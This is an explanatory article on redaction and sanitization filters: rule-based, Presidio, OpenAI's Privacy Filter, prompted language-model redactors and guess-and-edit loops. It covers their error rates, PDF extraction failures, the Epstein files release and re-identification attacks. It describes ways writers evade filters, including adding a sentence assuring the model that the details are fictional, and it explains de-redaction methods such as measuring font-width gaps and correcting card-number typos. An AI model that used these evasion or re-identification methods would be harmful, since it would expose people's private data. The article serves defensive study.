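# Language models as redaction and sanitization filters under adversarial pressure

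## What redaction filters do and who works against them

Redaction means removing or masking chosen parts of a text while leaving the rest unchanged. Sanitization is the broader task of making a document, or a whole dataset, safe to release or to train an AI model on. Software for this work long relied on fixed patterns and word lists. Organisations now also use language models, which can use the surrounding words to judge whether a string of digits is a phone number or an order number. Both kinds of software act as filters that take in text and are supposed to return a version without the sensitive content.

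Take a message to a software company's support desk:

> Hello, this is Ruth Okafor. I'm locked out of the billing portal again. My password is Tulip-Harbour-88 and my number is 020 7946 0182. Please ring after six, I'm the only vet on Skerry Island and I'm out on farms all day.

The name and the phone number are personally identifiable information (PII), information that identifies a person either alone or combined with other information. The password is a secret. The remark about the vet contains no name or number, but anyone who searches for the island's vet will find Okafor within a minute.

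The commonest operation on such a message is masking. The filter marks spans, which are continuous stretches of characters, and puts a label in place of each:

> Hello, this is [NAME]. I'm locked out of the billing portal again. My password is [SECRET] and my number is [PHONE]. Please ring after six, I'm the only vet on Skerry Island and I'm out on farms all day.

The filter leaves everything outside the spans unchanged, including the remark, because it looks only for names, numbers and secrets. Some systems insert an invented name or number instead of a label. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) write in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* that the advantage of this "hidden in plain sight" method is that a reader cannot tell a real name the filter missed from the invented ones around it.

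A filter can also rewrite the message:

> A customer who works outdoors cannot log in to the billing portal and asks for a call after six.

The rewrite removes the remark, but it also drops the word "again", which showed the support desk that this was a repeat fault, and nobody who sees only the new version would know. Rewriting removes clues that masking leaves behind, but the resulting text may no longer be accurate.

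The remaining option is for the filter to score the message as a whole and drop it from the dataset. This is sensible when the dataset still has a million similar messages, but it doesn't help when somebody has to answer Okafor.

The right operation depends partly on the content. Personal information usually sits in short spans, so masking works reasonably well on it. Confidential information, such as a password or the terms of an unannounced merger, does harm when the wrong people learn it, and it may fill one line or a whole file. Hazardous material, such as working instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, is harmful because of what a reader can do with it. Blacking out a few words seldom makes a hazardous laboratory protocol safe, because the dangerous information is spread over pages of text, so filters for training data tend to drop such documents whole.

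### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter has processed 1,000 support e-mails in which human annotators had already marked 2,000 sensitive items. The counts below are invented.

| | Filter removed it | Filter left it in |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive item | 1,960 | 40 |
| Harmless text | 140 | everything else |

The 40 items are misses and the 140 are over-redactions. Recall is the share of all sensitive items that the filter removed: 1,960 out of 2,000, or 98%. Precision is the share of removed items that were in fact sensitive: 1,960 out of 2,100, or about 93%. Developers often combine the two in a single score called F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

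F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 here is about 96%. F1 weights misses and over-redactions equally, so a filter with 1,960 correct removals, 140 misses and only 40 over-redactions would have the same F1 but leak three and a half times as much.

Recall also depends on the unit of counting. As Ford and colleagues note, evaluators may count every missed identifier or count the documents that contain at least one. The leak rate is the share of released documents with at least one miss. The 40 misses give a leak rate of 4% if they fall in 40 different e-mails, but only 0.1% if they all fall in one long thread. Long documents are more likely to contain a miss. In a file with 20 sensitive items, a filter that catches each item with 98% probability, independently of the others, will miss at least one about a third of the time.

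A harder problem is that recall counts all items equally. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), who test anonymization tools in *RAT-Bench*, point out that a tool can reach high recall by reliably removing low-risk details such as gender while missing dates of birth, which narrow down a person's identity far more. Recall also depends on how complete the annotation is. If the annotators of Okafor's e-mail marked the name, the number and the password but overlooked the remark about the vet, the masked version above scores 100%.

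### What each error costs

Over-redaction makes text less useful, though sometimes the loss is trivial. In OpenAI's sample e-mail introducing its Privacy Filter, a small model for masking personal details, one mask covers a product launch date, which identifies nobody. Ford and colleagues cite a much worse case, an early rule-based system for hospital notes whose precision reached at most 0.23 when others applied it to a new language. More than three quarters of what it removed was harmless, and a researcher would struggle to learn much from such notes.

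The owner still has the original, though, and can restore what the filter removed. Readers can press for this, but they don't always succeed. According to ABC News' *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate* (2026), a federal judge ordered the US Justice Department in the summer of 2026 to turn over more of its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein or explain why it was withholding them. The department declined to turn over more and defended its redactions.

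A miss in a public release has no such remedy. The publisher can withdraw the file, but not the copies that others have made. The victim's options then depend on which item was exposed. Okafor can change her password in a minute and her phone number with some trouble, but she cannot change the fact that she was the island's vet.

A missed identifier is easier to correct when the text is released into a closed setting. Ford and colleagues explain that approved researchers who find an identifier in clinical text usually have to report it to the team that runs the dataset, which can then investigate and correct the text. Misses are harder to correct once a model has been trained on the text, because correcting the dataset does not change the trained model. Krčo and colleagues consider it currently impossible to guarantee that a model will not memorise and possibly reproduce a sensitive sequence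 from its training data. An operator about to publish text or train on it therefore has good reason to accept more over-redaction in exchange for fewer misses, up to the point where the text is no longer worth releasing.

### Where filters run

Courts, ministries and police forces redact records before releasing them to the public, which includes people who are good at research. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), draft guidance from the European Data Protection Board, cites a case in which the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a press release contained personal data. Because the release was intended for journalists, the court had to consider what an investigative journalist could find out, which is more than an average reader could.

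Redaction filters are also used on text that organisations send to AI services. An employee might paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot, or a program might send a model a prompt with documents from a private database. The provider may keep the text in its logs, and Krčo and colleagues note that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use conversations with users to improve their models. A filter applied before the text leaves the organisation has to work quickly and leave a prompt that still makes sense. If the filter runs on the organisation's own machines, the unfiltered text never reaches an outside server.

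Hospitals and courts hold text that researchers want to study. In the experience of Ford and colleagues, most requests for clinical notes come from people who want to train software to extract facts from them or to run such software at scale. Training often requires someone to read a sample. Besides names, a note may contain identifying details, such as that the patient lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, or left prison on a particular date. Court judgments are similarly hard to redact because they have to recount what happened to the people in them. Ford and colleagues nevertheless judge the risk of re-identification to be very low for de-identified clinical text in secure data environments. They are judging the access controls as well as the filter, so their conclusion would not apply to the same notes on a public website.

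Filtering training data differs in scale, because a developer may filter millions of documents that no person will ever read. The same collection can contain customers' phone numbers, passwords left in code, and material that could help someone build a weapon, so the developer may need to mask parts of some documents and drop others entirely.

### The writer and the reader

Two kinds of people have an interest in a filter's failure, and they work at opposite ends of it.

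The writer acts before the filter runs and wants material to get through. The writer could be an employee sending a customer list past a company's outgoing-mail filter, or someone posting dangerous instructions in the hope that a developer will collect them for training. The writer controls every character of the input, and could spell out Okafor's number in words ("oh two oh, seven nine four six" and so on), split it across three lines, or add a sentence beside it assuring the model that all the details are fictional. The writer usually can't see the filter, but if anyone can download it, the writer can test versions in private until one passes. A service that visibly blocks some messages and accepts others gives similar feedback more slowly.

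Plenty of text looks like an attempt to evade the filter when nobody intended one. Okafor might spell out the number from habit, or a speech-recognition program might do it. HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives the example of "5/97" in a medical record, which could be a date or a ratio, and warns that abbreviations known only to a few employees can lead to needless redactions as well as missed ones. The test texts of Krčo and colleagues reflect this range. Some state an identifier in its standard form, some state it in an unusual or obfuscated form, and some only imply it. A filter that fails on an unusual form fails whether or not the writer meant to evade it. But accidental variations don't adapt to the filter, so they get through at a roughly steady rate, whereas a writer who finds one form that works can use it every time.

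The reader gets the text after its release and tries to recover what the filter removed or work out whom the text is about. This person cannot change the text or the filter, but has the whole output, as much time as they choose to spend, and any other source they can find. Ford and colleagues describe three routes to a patient's identity. The reader may find an identifier that the filter missed, recognise a unique sequence of events, or break the encryption behind the codes that replace patients' names. The last two can work even if the filter missed no identifiers. Krčo and colleagues use a language model as the reader and have it infer personal attributes from text that an anonymization tool has already processed, which makes it practical to repeat the attack over thousands of documents.

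### How much protection the law asks for

Privacy law focuses mostly on whether a reader could identify someone. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), does not apply to anonymous information. Deciding whether a person is identifiable requires considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the holder of the data or anyone else, given objective factors such as cost, time and available technology.

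The EDPB's draft, which the board adopted for public consultation in July 2026, explains how to apply this. The likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in reality. Facts that each fit many people can identify someone when combined. For example, many people on a street may wear black suits and many may be walking dogs, while only one does both. Depending on who might receive the data, the possible readers include friends, colleagues, journalists, rogue employees and criminals. The board cautions against assuming that someone will not try to identify a person because they lack a motive. The same text can be anonymous for one recipient and personal data for another.

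According to the draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the protection works for every individual in it, so good average protection is not enough. Text that was anonymous on release can also become personal data again later, as techniques improve and more information becomes available.

EU lawmakers are revising the GDPR, and the European Commission had proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

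The US rule for health records under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) allows two methods of de-identification. Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that there is a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the records, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and documents the analysis. Under Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, most geographic units smaller than a state and all parts of dates except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the person. The Department of Health and Human Services acknowledges that both methods leave a risk of identification that is very small but "not zero".

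Pattern matching is more or less enough to find phone numbers, but not every identifier that Safe Harbor requires organisations to remove. The list ends with "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", and the rule covers free text as well as database fields. HHS gives the example of a note describing a patient as executive vice president of the state university, and concludes that the organisation must remove the description. If Okafor's message had been a clinical note, the organisation would also have had to remove the remark about the island's only vet.

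## Getting text out of files and removing it from them

Okafor's message was plain text, which a filter can read directly, but much of what courts, hospitals and ministries redact arrives as PDFs, scans and spreadsheets. For these, one program has to extract the text before the detector can mark spans, and another then has to find those spans in the original file and remove them. A mistake in either of these steps can leave sensitive text in the released file even if the detector is perfect.

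### From the page to plain text

A PDF page exported from a word processor contains the text's characters and instructions for where to draw them. A scanned page is a picture, so optical character recognition (OCR) software has to work out the characters. The software often stores its result as an invisible text layer over the picture so that readers can search and copy the text.

Extraction software has to rebuild lines and paragraphs from the positions of the characters, and it often gets tables wrong. Suppose the support desk had kept Okafor's details in a table, with "Password" at the top of one column and "Tulip-Harbour-88" several rows down. If the software runs the cells together in a different order, a detector that relies on the nearby word "Password" will miss the password. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, had to repair flattened tables when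 they extracted text for their test documents, and found that language models used for OCR tended to impose uniform formatting that lost the documents' structure.

OCR may also skip a handwritten note in the margin or a faint line in a fax. The detector never receives the skipped words, and the released page still shows them. If extraction captures 97 of every 100 sensitive items, even a perfect detector removes only 97. An evaluator who tests that detector on the extracted text will still measure 100% recall, because the other three items aren't in the test. Finding them requires comparing the extracted text with the page.

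Some models can read an image of a page directly, which avoids part of this problem. But the image shows only visible content, so these models can miss a hidden spreadsheet column or an old text layer that other software can still read.

### From spans to a finished file

The detector returns character positions or a list of words, and the software has to turn these into rectangles on the page. A name that runs over a line break needs two rectangles. If OCR has misread "Okafor" as "Okaf0r" and a language model lists the name with its correct spelling, a search for that spelling finds nothing and the software draws no rectangle.

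The software then has to delete the characters inside each rectangle. Drawing a black box over them doesn't do this, because a PDF can store the box and the text beneath it as separate objects, so a reader can still select and copy the text. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) tested 11 PDF redaction tools found by searching the web, and two of them left the full text in place. The paper also reports more than 6,000 redactions of this kind in public documents, including US court filings in which whole paragraphs could still be copied.

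Such mistakes can disrupt a court case. *Dangers of digital redaction in the age of AI* (Gardner, 2026) describes an Australian lawsuit in which a man representing himself could read hidden text in documents the other side had produced. The other side's lawyers claimed the text was privileged and applied to halt the case permanently, arguing that they could no longer get a fair trial.

The same name may also appear in the file's author field, in a comment or in the text layer behind a scan. Flattening, which turns each page into a picture, removes most of this if the software doesn't copy the old metadata into the new file. Readers can't search a picture, so a publisher who needs searchable text has to run OCR again on the flattened pages rather than reattach the old text layer, which would restore the names.

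Large collections also contain several copies of the same text, such as an email, the replies that quote it and a scanned printout. If a reviewer masks the sender in one copy and the date in another, a reader who finds both can read the whole email.

### Recovering a name from the gap it leaves

Even after the software has deleted a name, the words on either side usually stay where they were, so the gap between them is as wide as the name. In most fonts the letters differ in width. In the version of Times New Roman that Bland and colleagues measured, a capital W is more than three times as wide as an i. Adding up their letter widths, in the units of the font file, gives these totals for four surnames of six letters each:

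| Surname | Width |
|---|---|
| Parker | 5,347 |
| Okafor | 5,802 |
| Harrod | 5,802 |
| Walker | 6,027 |

A reader who measures a gap of 5,802 units can rule out Parker and Walker but cannot tell Okafor from Harrod.

Files made with Microsoft Word contain another clue that may distinguish the two. Word's layout of a line doesn't exactly match the widths in the font. When Word saves a PDF, it adds up the difference from left to right and shifts a letter slightly whenever the total gets large enough. The shifts after a name therefore depend partly on the letters in the name. If someone redacts the name in the saved PDF, many tools leave those shifts in place. The shifts are too small to see, but a program can read them from the file.

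Bland and colleagues wrote a program, Edact-Ray, that uses both clues. It takes a list of candidate names, calculates the gap and the shifts each would have produced, and discards those that don't match the file. An ordinary laptop could eliminate about 80,000 candidates a second. If the right name isn't on the list, the program returns a wrong answer or none.

To measure the danger, the researchers simulated redactions in text from the *New York Times*. They calculated how often a reader would be right if they guessed the most common matching name. The results below are for 10-point text.

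| Font and source of the PDF | Surname | First name and surname |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, no shifts (as from Google Docs) | 28% | 4% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 59% | 20% |
| Calibri, no shifts | 66% | 16% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 81% | 38% |

These averages give common names more weight. If every surname on the list is equally likely, the 81% falls to 33%. A rare name like Okafor is therefore safer against a reader who starts from a list of all American surnames, but many readers can start from a much shorter list. The researchers estimate that a typical Word document leaks about 13 bits of information about a surname, enough to pick out one person among roughly 8,000, such as the employees of a company. Phone numbers are safer, because the digits in a font almost always have the same width.

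Bland and colleagues found over 300 redactions in public documents that were vulnerable to this method even though the text had been removed. Flattening makes the measurement less exact, but the gap stays about the same width. A publisher can hide more by also redacting the neighbouring words, or by making every gap a standard size. The problem disappears in a plain-text release, because a label such as [NAME] takes up the same space whatever it replaces.

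### What the Epstein release exposed and withheld

Many of these problems occurred in the US Justice Department's release of its files on Jeffrey Epstein. A November 2025 law gave the department 30 days to publish the files in a searchable format. The department could redact victims' personal information, among other things, but could not redact anything merely because it was embarrassing. It published about 3.5 million pages between December 19, 2025, and January 30, 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026).

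The review was largely manual. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote in a letter to Congress, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), that more than 500 staff did the first review and 40 lawyers then checked samples of it. Polantz's *DOJ pleads with lawyers to get through ‘grind’ of Epstein files* quotes an email in which the head of the criminal division asked reviewers for 1,000 pages a day, or about 29 seconds a page over eight hours.

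In the U.S. Department of Justice's review of the Epstein files, software highlighted names from a confidential list of victims. The department's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026) warned reviewers that the highlighting could miss misspelt names and did not work on images or Excel files, where they had to look for names themselves. A language model might have recognised the misspellings, but it could have helped with the images only if it could read them or received their text from OCR.

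On February 2 the department acknowledged that it had released several thousand documents and media items that might identify victims, and said it had taken them down. The victims' lawyers told a New York court that the harm was "irreversible". Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* covers a later lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs say the department published identifying information about more than 100 survivors and that Google and xAI continue to republish it. The department argues the disclosure wasn't wilful.

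The court's opinion doesn't break the exposures down by cause. One possible cause is that the list of names grew during the review, as victims' lawyers supplied more. If a name was added after a reviewer had cleared a page containing it, the name would be released unmasked unless someone searched the cleared pages again.

Some names in the Epstein files were readable because they had been covered with boxes but not deleted. Omar Alhait works at Reducto, which extracted text from the files for JMail, a website for searching Epstein's emails. According to BigGo Finance's *Reducto's Alhait and Agarwal* (2026), Alhait said that Reducto could see the names behind the boxes in some files, and that JMail's developers had to redact them again. A better detector would not have helped with those files, because the right words had already been found.

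Other file problems led the department to publish too little. Some files would not load into the review software, and the department neither reviewed nor released them. It also left out documents in foreign languages, because its first-level reviewers couldn't judge whether they were relevant. Withholding documents nobody could read protects victims, but it doesn't satisfy a law that requires publication.

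Reviewers also masked too much. The department re-released a 119-page grand jury document after a news report that it was completely blacked out, according to The Signal's *DOJ says it re-released 119 pages of Epstein files that were redacted* (2025). Some of the heavy masking was deliberate. Reviewers had to cover the face of every woman in an image, except Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell and well-known public figures, because they couldn't tell who was a victim. Other masks were left over from before the department decided, partway through the review, to stop redacting the names of certain people it had been treating as victims. It stopped masking those names on new pages but told Congress that inconsistencies probably remained.

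### The lawsuit and the review software

In April 2026 Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist, sued over the release. On June 25 Judge Emmet Sullivan granted her request for a preliminary injunction. She had asked the court to make the department justify masking the senders and recipients of eight emails and the names of possible co-conspirators in two other documents. Her request also covered notes of FBI interviews, the foreign-language files and a published log of redactions. The department had argued only that the court lacked the power to hear the case, so the judge treated her claims about the files as conceded.

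On September 16 Sullivan rejected the department's explanation for leaving the foreign-language files unreviewed, but declined to hold its head, Todd Blanche, in contempt, according to The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026). In October an appeals court refused to pause the review of those files. *Justice Department Appeals Order to Release Epstein FBI Interview Notes* (Jana, 2026) reports that Sullivan ordered the department on November 9 to publish redacted copies of handwritten notes from three FBI interviews, and that the department appealed eight days later. These orders concern officials' decisions about what to withhold, and neither court blamed AI in them.

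In November, the department filed a sworn declaration about how it had reviewed the files. The declaration names Everlaw, a document-review platform, as the software the department used, according to Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026). Phang drew attention to instructions for applying redactions in batches and for changing or removing them. Everlaw offers generative AI tools, but Raw Story reports that it was unclear whether reviewers had used them in the work Phang discussed.

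Critics of the department have made stronger claims. Phang (2026) wrote that Blanche had admitted to using AI software "to redact & withhold documents". Legal AF (2026), in *DOJ SLIPS UP and ADMITS it used Translation and AI Software*, inferred that the department had probably used Everlaw's built-in translation function. Using a platform that has these features doesn't show that reviewers turned them on, or that a model chose any of the redactions. The department's administrative record may provide better evidence, since it could include the reviewers' instructions. Phang said the judge had ordered the department to produce the record by December 1.

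Phang also asked why Epstein's email address was blacked out. The protocol had told reviewers to mask other email addresses but leave Epstein's visible. A reviewer working at 29 seconds a page could easily forget the exception, and a batch redaction of everything containing an @ sign would make the same mistake thousands of times without any AI.

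## How rules, classifiers and language models find what to remove

Masking everything that contains an @ sign is about the simplest form of detection there is. The sentence below, from an invented note at Okafor's support desk, gives more capable designs something harder to work on:

> Ruth Okafor, the only vet on Skerry Island, wants a refund for order 5520 1938 4471 0026 on card 4063 7027 6175 2036.

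The desk's staff want to remove the name, the card number and ideally the remark about the vet, but keep the order number so they can look up the purchase.

### Patterns and checksums

A rule-based filter usually describes a card number with a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. A simple one is:

`\b\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}\b`

Here `\d{4}` stands for four digits, `[ -]?` for an optional space or hyphen, and `\b` for the edge of a word or number. The pattern matches the card number, but also the order number.

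A calculation called the Luhn checksum can usually tell them apart, because card issuers choose the last digit of each number to make it pass. The filter starts at the right-hand end and doubles every second digit, subtracting 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and a valid card number gives a multiple of 10. The card number above is a synthetic one from Krčo and colleagues, and it works out like this:

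| Digit | 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The total is 60, so the filter masks the number. The order number gives 63 and stays.

About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the test, so the filter would still wrongly remove some order numbers at a desk with thousands of them. The checksum also causes misses. If Okafor mistypes one digit of the card number, the total is never a multiple of 10, so the filter leaves the number in place. A reader who suspects a typing error can then try to correct it. Only one replacement digit in each of the 16 positions makes the total a multiple of 10, so there are only 16 numbers to try.

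Rules can also use the surrounding text. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on synthetic CVs. Their pattern for birth dates masks a date only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so employment dates stay readable. Their filters also take the applicant's name from the system that supplied the CV and search the text for it. The support desk could find "Ruth Okafor" the same way, because it already has her account. But if she mentioned a colleague, no pattern would find the colleague's name.

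### Presidio's confidence scores

Presidio (2026), Microsoft's free redaction toolkit, runs separate detectors called recognizers. One recognizer might combine a pattern with a checksum, as above. Another uses spaCy, an open-source language library with a statistical model that marks probable names. The model learned from labelled sentences, so it can mark "Ruth Okafor" without having the name on a list.

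Presidio gives each match a confidence score between 0 and 1. Microsoft's *Example 6* shows how this works for US ZIP codes. Five digits in a row could be many things, so the pattern alone scores only 0.01. If a context word such as "zip" appears nearby, Presidio adds 0.35, then raises the resulting 0.36 to 0.4, the minimum for a match with context. The context word can also come from outside the text, such as from a spreadsheet column heading. That would help with the password in the support desk's table if the extraction software had kept the heading.

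The operator chooses the minimum score at which a match counts. The default in Microsoft's code is 0, so even the bare five-digit match counts. Yashwant and colleagues set it to 0.4. The developers of Equalify, which screens course materials, set it to 0.85. They also switched off name recognition, which would leave Okafor's name in the text, because the name model kept marking technical terms, company names and job titles.

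Yashwant and colleagues kept the name model and corrected its mistakes. It sometimes extended a name into the address on the next line, and it had marked "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. They ended every name at the line break and made a list of words that cancel a match. The list works for warehouse CVs, but it could also leave in the name of someone called Jack.

In the support desk's sentence, Presidio would probably mask the name and the card number. It might also mask "Skerry Island" if the operator asked for locations, but it has nothing that would recognise "the only vet" as a clue.

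### Labelling every token

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, uses one model for the whole task. The model is a token classifier, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and labels each one without writing new text.

To build the filter, OpenAI first trained an ordinary text-generating model, according to the model card (OpenAI, 2026). It then replaced the output layer, which predicted the next token, with one that scores privacy labels. A text-generating model uses only the words before a token, so OpenAI changed the model to use the words after it too. This matters in a sentence such as "442 222 47571 is my home landline number", where the words that identify the number come after it.

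The model has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, but uses only about 50 million of them per token. Each of its eight layers contains 128 small subnetworks called experts and activates four of them for each token. This lets the filter run on a laptop or in a web browser.

In each layer, a token can use information from the 128 tokens on either side of it, a window of 257 tokens including itself. Information can travel further through successive layers, but eight layers can carry it at most 1,024 tokens in either direction. The filter accepts documents of up to 128,000 tokens, so most of the text in a long document cannot affect a given word's label.

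The eight categories are people, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. Each category has four labels, for a token that begins a span, lies inside it, ends it or forms a span by itself. One more label marks background text, for a total of 33.

None of the categories covers occupations, so "the only vet" would stay. The filter may or may not mask the order number. OpenAI's category for account numbers includes "other account identifier", and in its sample e-mail the filter masks the number of a project file.

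### Decoding whole label paths

For every token, the model produces a probability for each of the 33 labels. The simplest way to use them is to take the most probable label for each token separately. Suppose the model splits Okafor's name into three tokens and gives these probabilities, which are invented and leave out the other categories:

| Token | Background | Begin | Inside | End | Single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
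| Ruth | 5% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Oka | 45% | 10% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| for | 30% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

Choosing the top label for each token gives the sequence begin, background, end. This sequence is invalid because a span that has begun must end before background text can follow. Software that used these labels anyway would leave "Oka", the token labeled background, in the released text.

Privacy Filter instead uses Viterbi decoding, an algorithm that finds the best-scoring path of labels through the whole text and rules out impossible ones. Without any adjustments, the score of a path is the product of its probabilities:

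- begin, inside, end: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.168
- single, background, background: 0.35 × 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.047
- background throughout: 0.05 × 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.007

The other possible paths also score far below 0.168, so the filter masks the full name. The uncertain middle token gets the right label because its neighbours make sense only if it belongs to the name. Three tokens with 33 labels each allow 35,937 combinations, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them all because at each token it keeps only the best path so far that ends in each label.

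Software Mansion's *Interface*, documentation for an app developer's version of the filter, lists six bias settings that operators can use to adjust the decoder. They make it easier or harder for the decoder to stay in background text, enter a span, continue it, end it, return to background text afterwards, or go straight into another span. The decoder adds the bias to the logarithm of the path's score, so a bias of 0.5 multiplies the score by about 1.65.

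Suppose a rare surname has a 40% probability of being a one-token name and a 60% probability of being background. With all biases at zero, the filter leaves it in. With a bias of 0.5 towards entering a span, the name's score rises to 0.66 and the filter masks it. If the probabilities are accurate, four of every ten such words are names, so the new setting catches four more names but also masks six harmless words. This raises recall and usually lowers precision.

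Developers can easily get these settings wrong. Software Mansion states that positive values encourage a step, but contradicts this in its note on entering spans, which recommends a negative value for higher recall. Developers can also leave out the decoder without noticing. One of OpenAI's code samples on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, takes the top label for each token, so a filter built from it has neither the path decoding nor the biases.

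### Telling a language model what to remove

A prompted redactor is a general language model given instructions in plain language. The support desk could ask it to remove names, payment details and anything that would let a neighbour recognise the customer, but keep order numbers. This instruction covers the remark about the vet, which has no fixed format and fits none of Privacy Filter's labels.

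The model can respond with a list of what to remove. For comparison, Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, prompted GPT-4o to list all PII as exact strings, and a program then searched the original for each one. For the support desk, the list might contain "Ruth Okafor", "the only vet on Skerry Island" and the card number. The program does the masking, so the model cannot change any other words.

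The search needs an exact match, so if the model returned a card number without its spaces, the number would stay in the text. The program can detect the failed search and raise an error. A customer called May is a harder case, because a list of strings doesn't show whether "May" means the customer or the month.

The alternative is to have the model write out the whole text again. Anthropic's *PII purifier*, a ready-made prompt for its Claude models, instructs the model to replace identifying information with "XXX". The prompt includes a warning that people may disguise details by putting spaces or line breaks between the characters. If the text contains no PII, the model should copy it word for word.

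Anthropic's example is a short chat in which Hannah gives Joe her address, 4085 Paco Ln, Los Altos CA 94306. In the output, both names become XXX, so a reader can no longer tell who is speaking. The address becomes "XXXX XXX Ln, XXX XXX XXXXX", which leaves "Ln" in place and shows how many digits the house number had. These leaks are small, but the prompt asked for three Xs each time, and nothing in this design enforces that instruction.

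When a language model generates the redacted text, nothing forces it to copy the unredacted parts correctly. In *PRvL*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) train models on pairs of original and redacted sentences, which makes faithful copying more likely, but the models can still correct a spelling or drop a line. A token classifier only marks the spans to remove, and the program copies everything else from the original, so the text outside those spans cannot change.

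Writing out the text also takes a model as long as generating a new document of the same length. Anthropic's sample code limits the output to 1,000 tokens, so a developer who used it unchanged on a long report would get back only the beginning.

### Guessing and editing in turn

Some identifying clues are hard to list in advance. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) quotes an online comment whose author walked over to see the "left shark" after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark was a costumed dancer who became famous at the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so a reader who remembers the show can work out where the author lived.

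Their method uses one model to find such clues and another to remove them:

1. The operator lists the attributes to protect, such as age, location and occupation.
2. The guessing model tries to infer each attribute from the text.
3. The editing model receives the text and the guesses, and it removes or generalises the words that gave the attributes away.
4. The guessing model tries again on the edited text. The loop stops when it can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

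Both models receive only the current version of the text, so the guesses depend on what a reader could still find in it. For the remark about Okafor, the guessing model might first infer that the customer is a vet on Skerry Island. The editing model then changes the remark to "who treats animals on a small island", but the guessing model still infers a vet. After another edit, the remark reads "who lives on a small island", and the guesses fail.

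In tests on 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 41.6% from the comments edited through five rounds of the loop. The guesses seem to help the editing. When Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 edit the text repeatedly without the guesses, five rounds gave less protection than two rounds of the full loop.

Each round also removes some of the meaning. In a study with 50 participants, the score for how well the text kept its meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. Azure's commercial masking service, which replaces whole spans, scored lower, at 0.47.

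Text may still be unsafe when the guessing model fails, because a stronger model, or a neighbour who knows the island, may succeed. The opposite problem occurs when the model guesses from stereotypes. In an example from Staab and colleagues, the editing model had removed every mention of the author's sex from comments about shades of lipstick. The guess "female" was still correct, and only deleting the topic would have removed the basis for it.

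The loop depends heavily on its list of attributes. Krčo and colleagues tested it on texts that stated identifiers in their standard form. An attacker could re-identify 2% of the people when the list included all 15 types of identifier, and 44% when it included a random five of them. An operator who doesn't think to list "occupation" may therefore do little to protect the island's vet.

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the editing model the guess, but also the reasoning that led to it and a list of the words most likely to have contributed. The list comes from a language model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each word before it answers. The reasoning and the list help the editing model find the relevant words, but the operator still has to name the attributes.

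### Choosing between the designs

The table leaves aside mistakes in detection and compares what each design allows.

| Design | What it can find in principle | How to change the policy | Same output every time | Can change unmasked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed formats and listed terms | Edit the rules | Yes | No |
| Presidio | Also names that are on no list | Edit recognizers and thresholds | Yes, with the same versions | No |
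| Privacy Filter | Eight categories, using context | Retrain to add a category | Nearly always | No |
| Prompted, listing spans | Any passage the prompt describes | Edit the prompt | Not guaranteed | No |
| Prompted, writing out | Any passage the prompt describes | Edit the prompt | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Guess-and-edit loop | Clues to the listed attributes | Edit the list | Not guaranteed | Yes, by design |

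An operator can ignore one of Privacy Filter's categories without retraining, for example to keep phone numbers. Adding a category, such as job titles, requires labelled examples and further training. GLiNER, a family of small span-marking models, takes category names as input along with the text, so the operator can change the categories for each document. But Brynjólfsson and colleagues found that it worked best with the labels it was trained on.

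A prompt is easy to edit, but the model may not apply the new policy equally well to every kind of detail. Krčo and colleagues added all 15 of their identifier types to Anthropic's prompt. Fewer people could then be identified from details in standard form, but the change made little difference for details that were only implied or were written in an unusual form.

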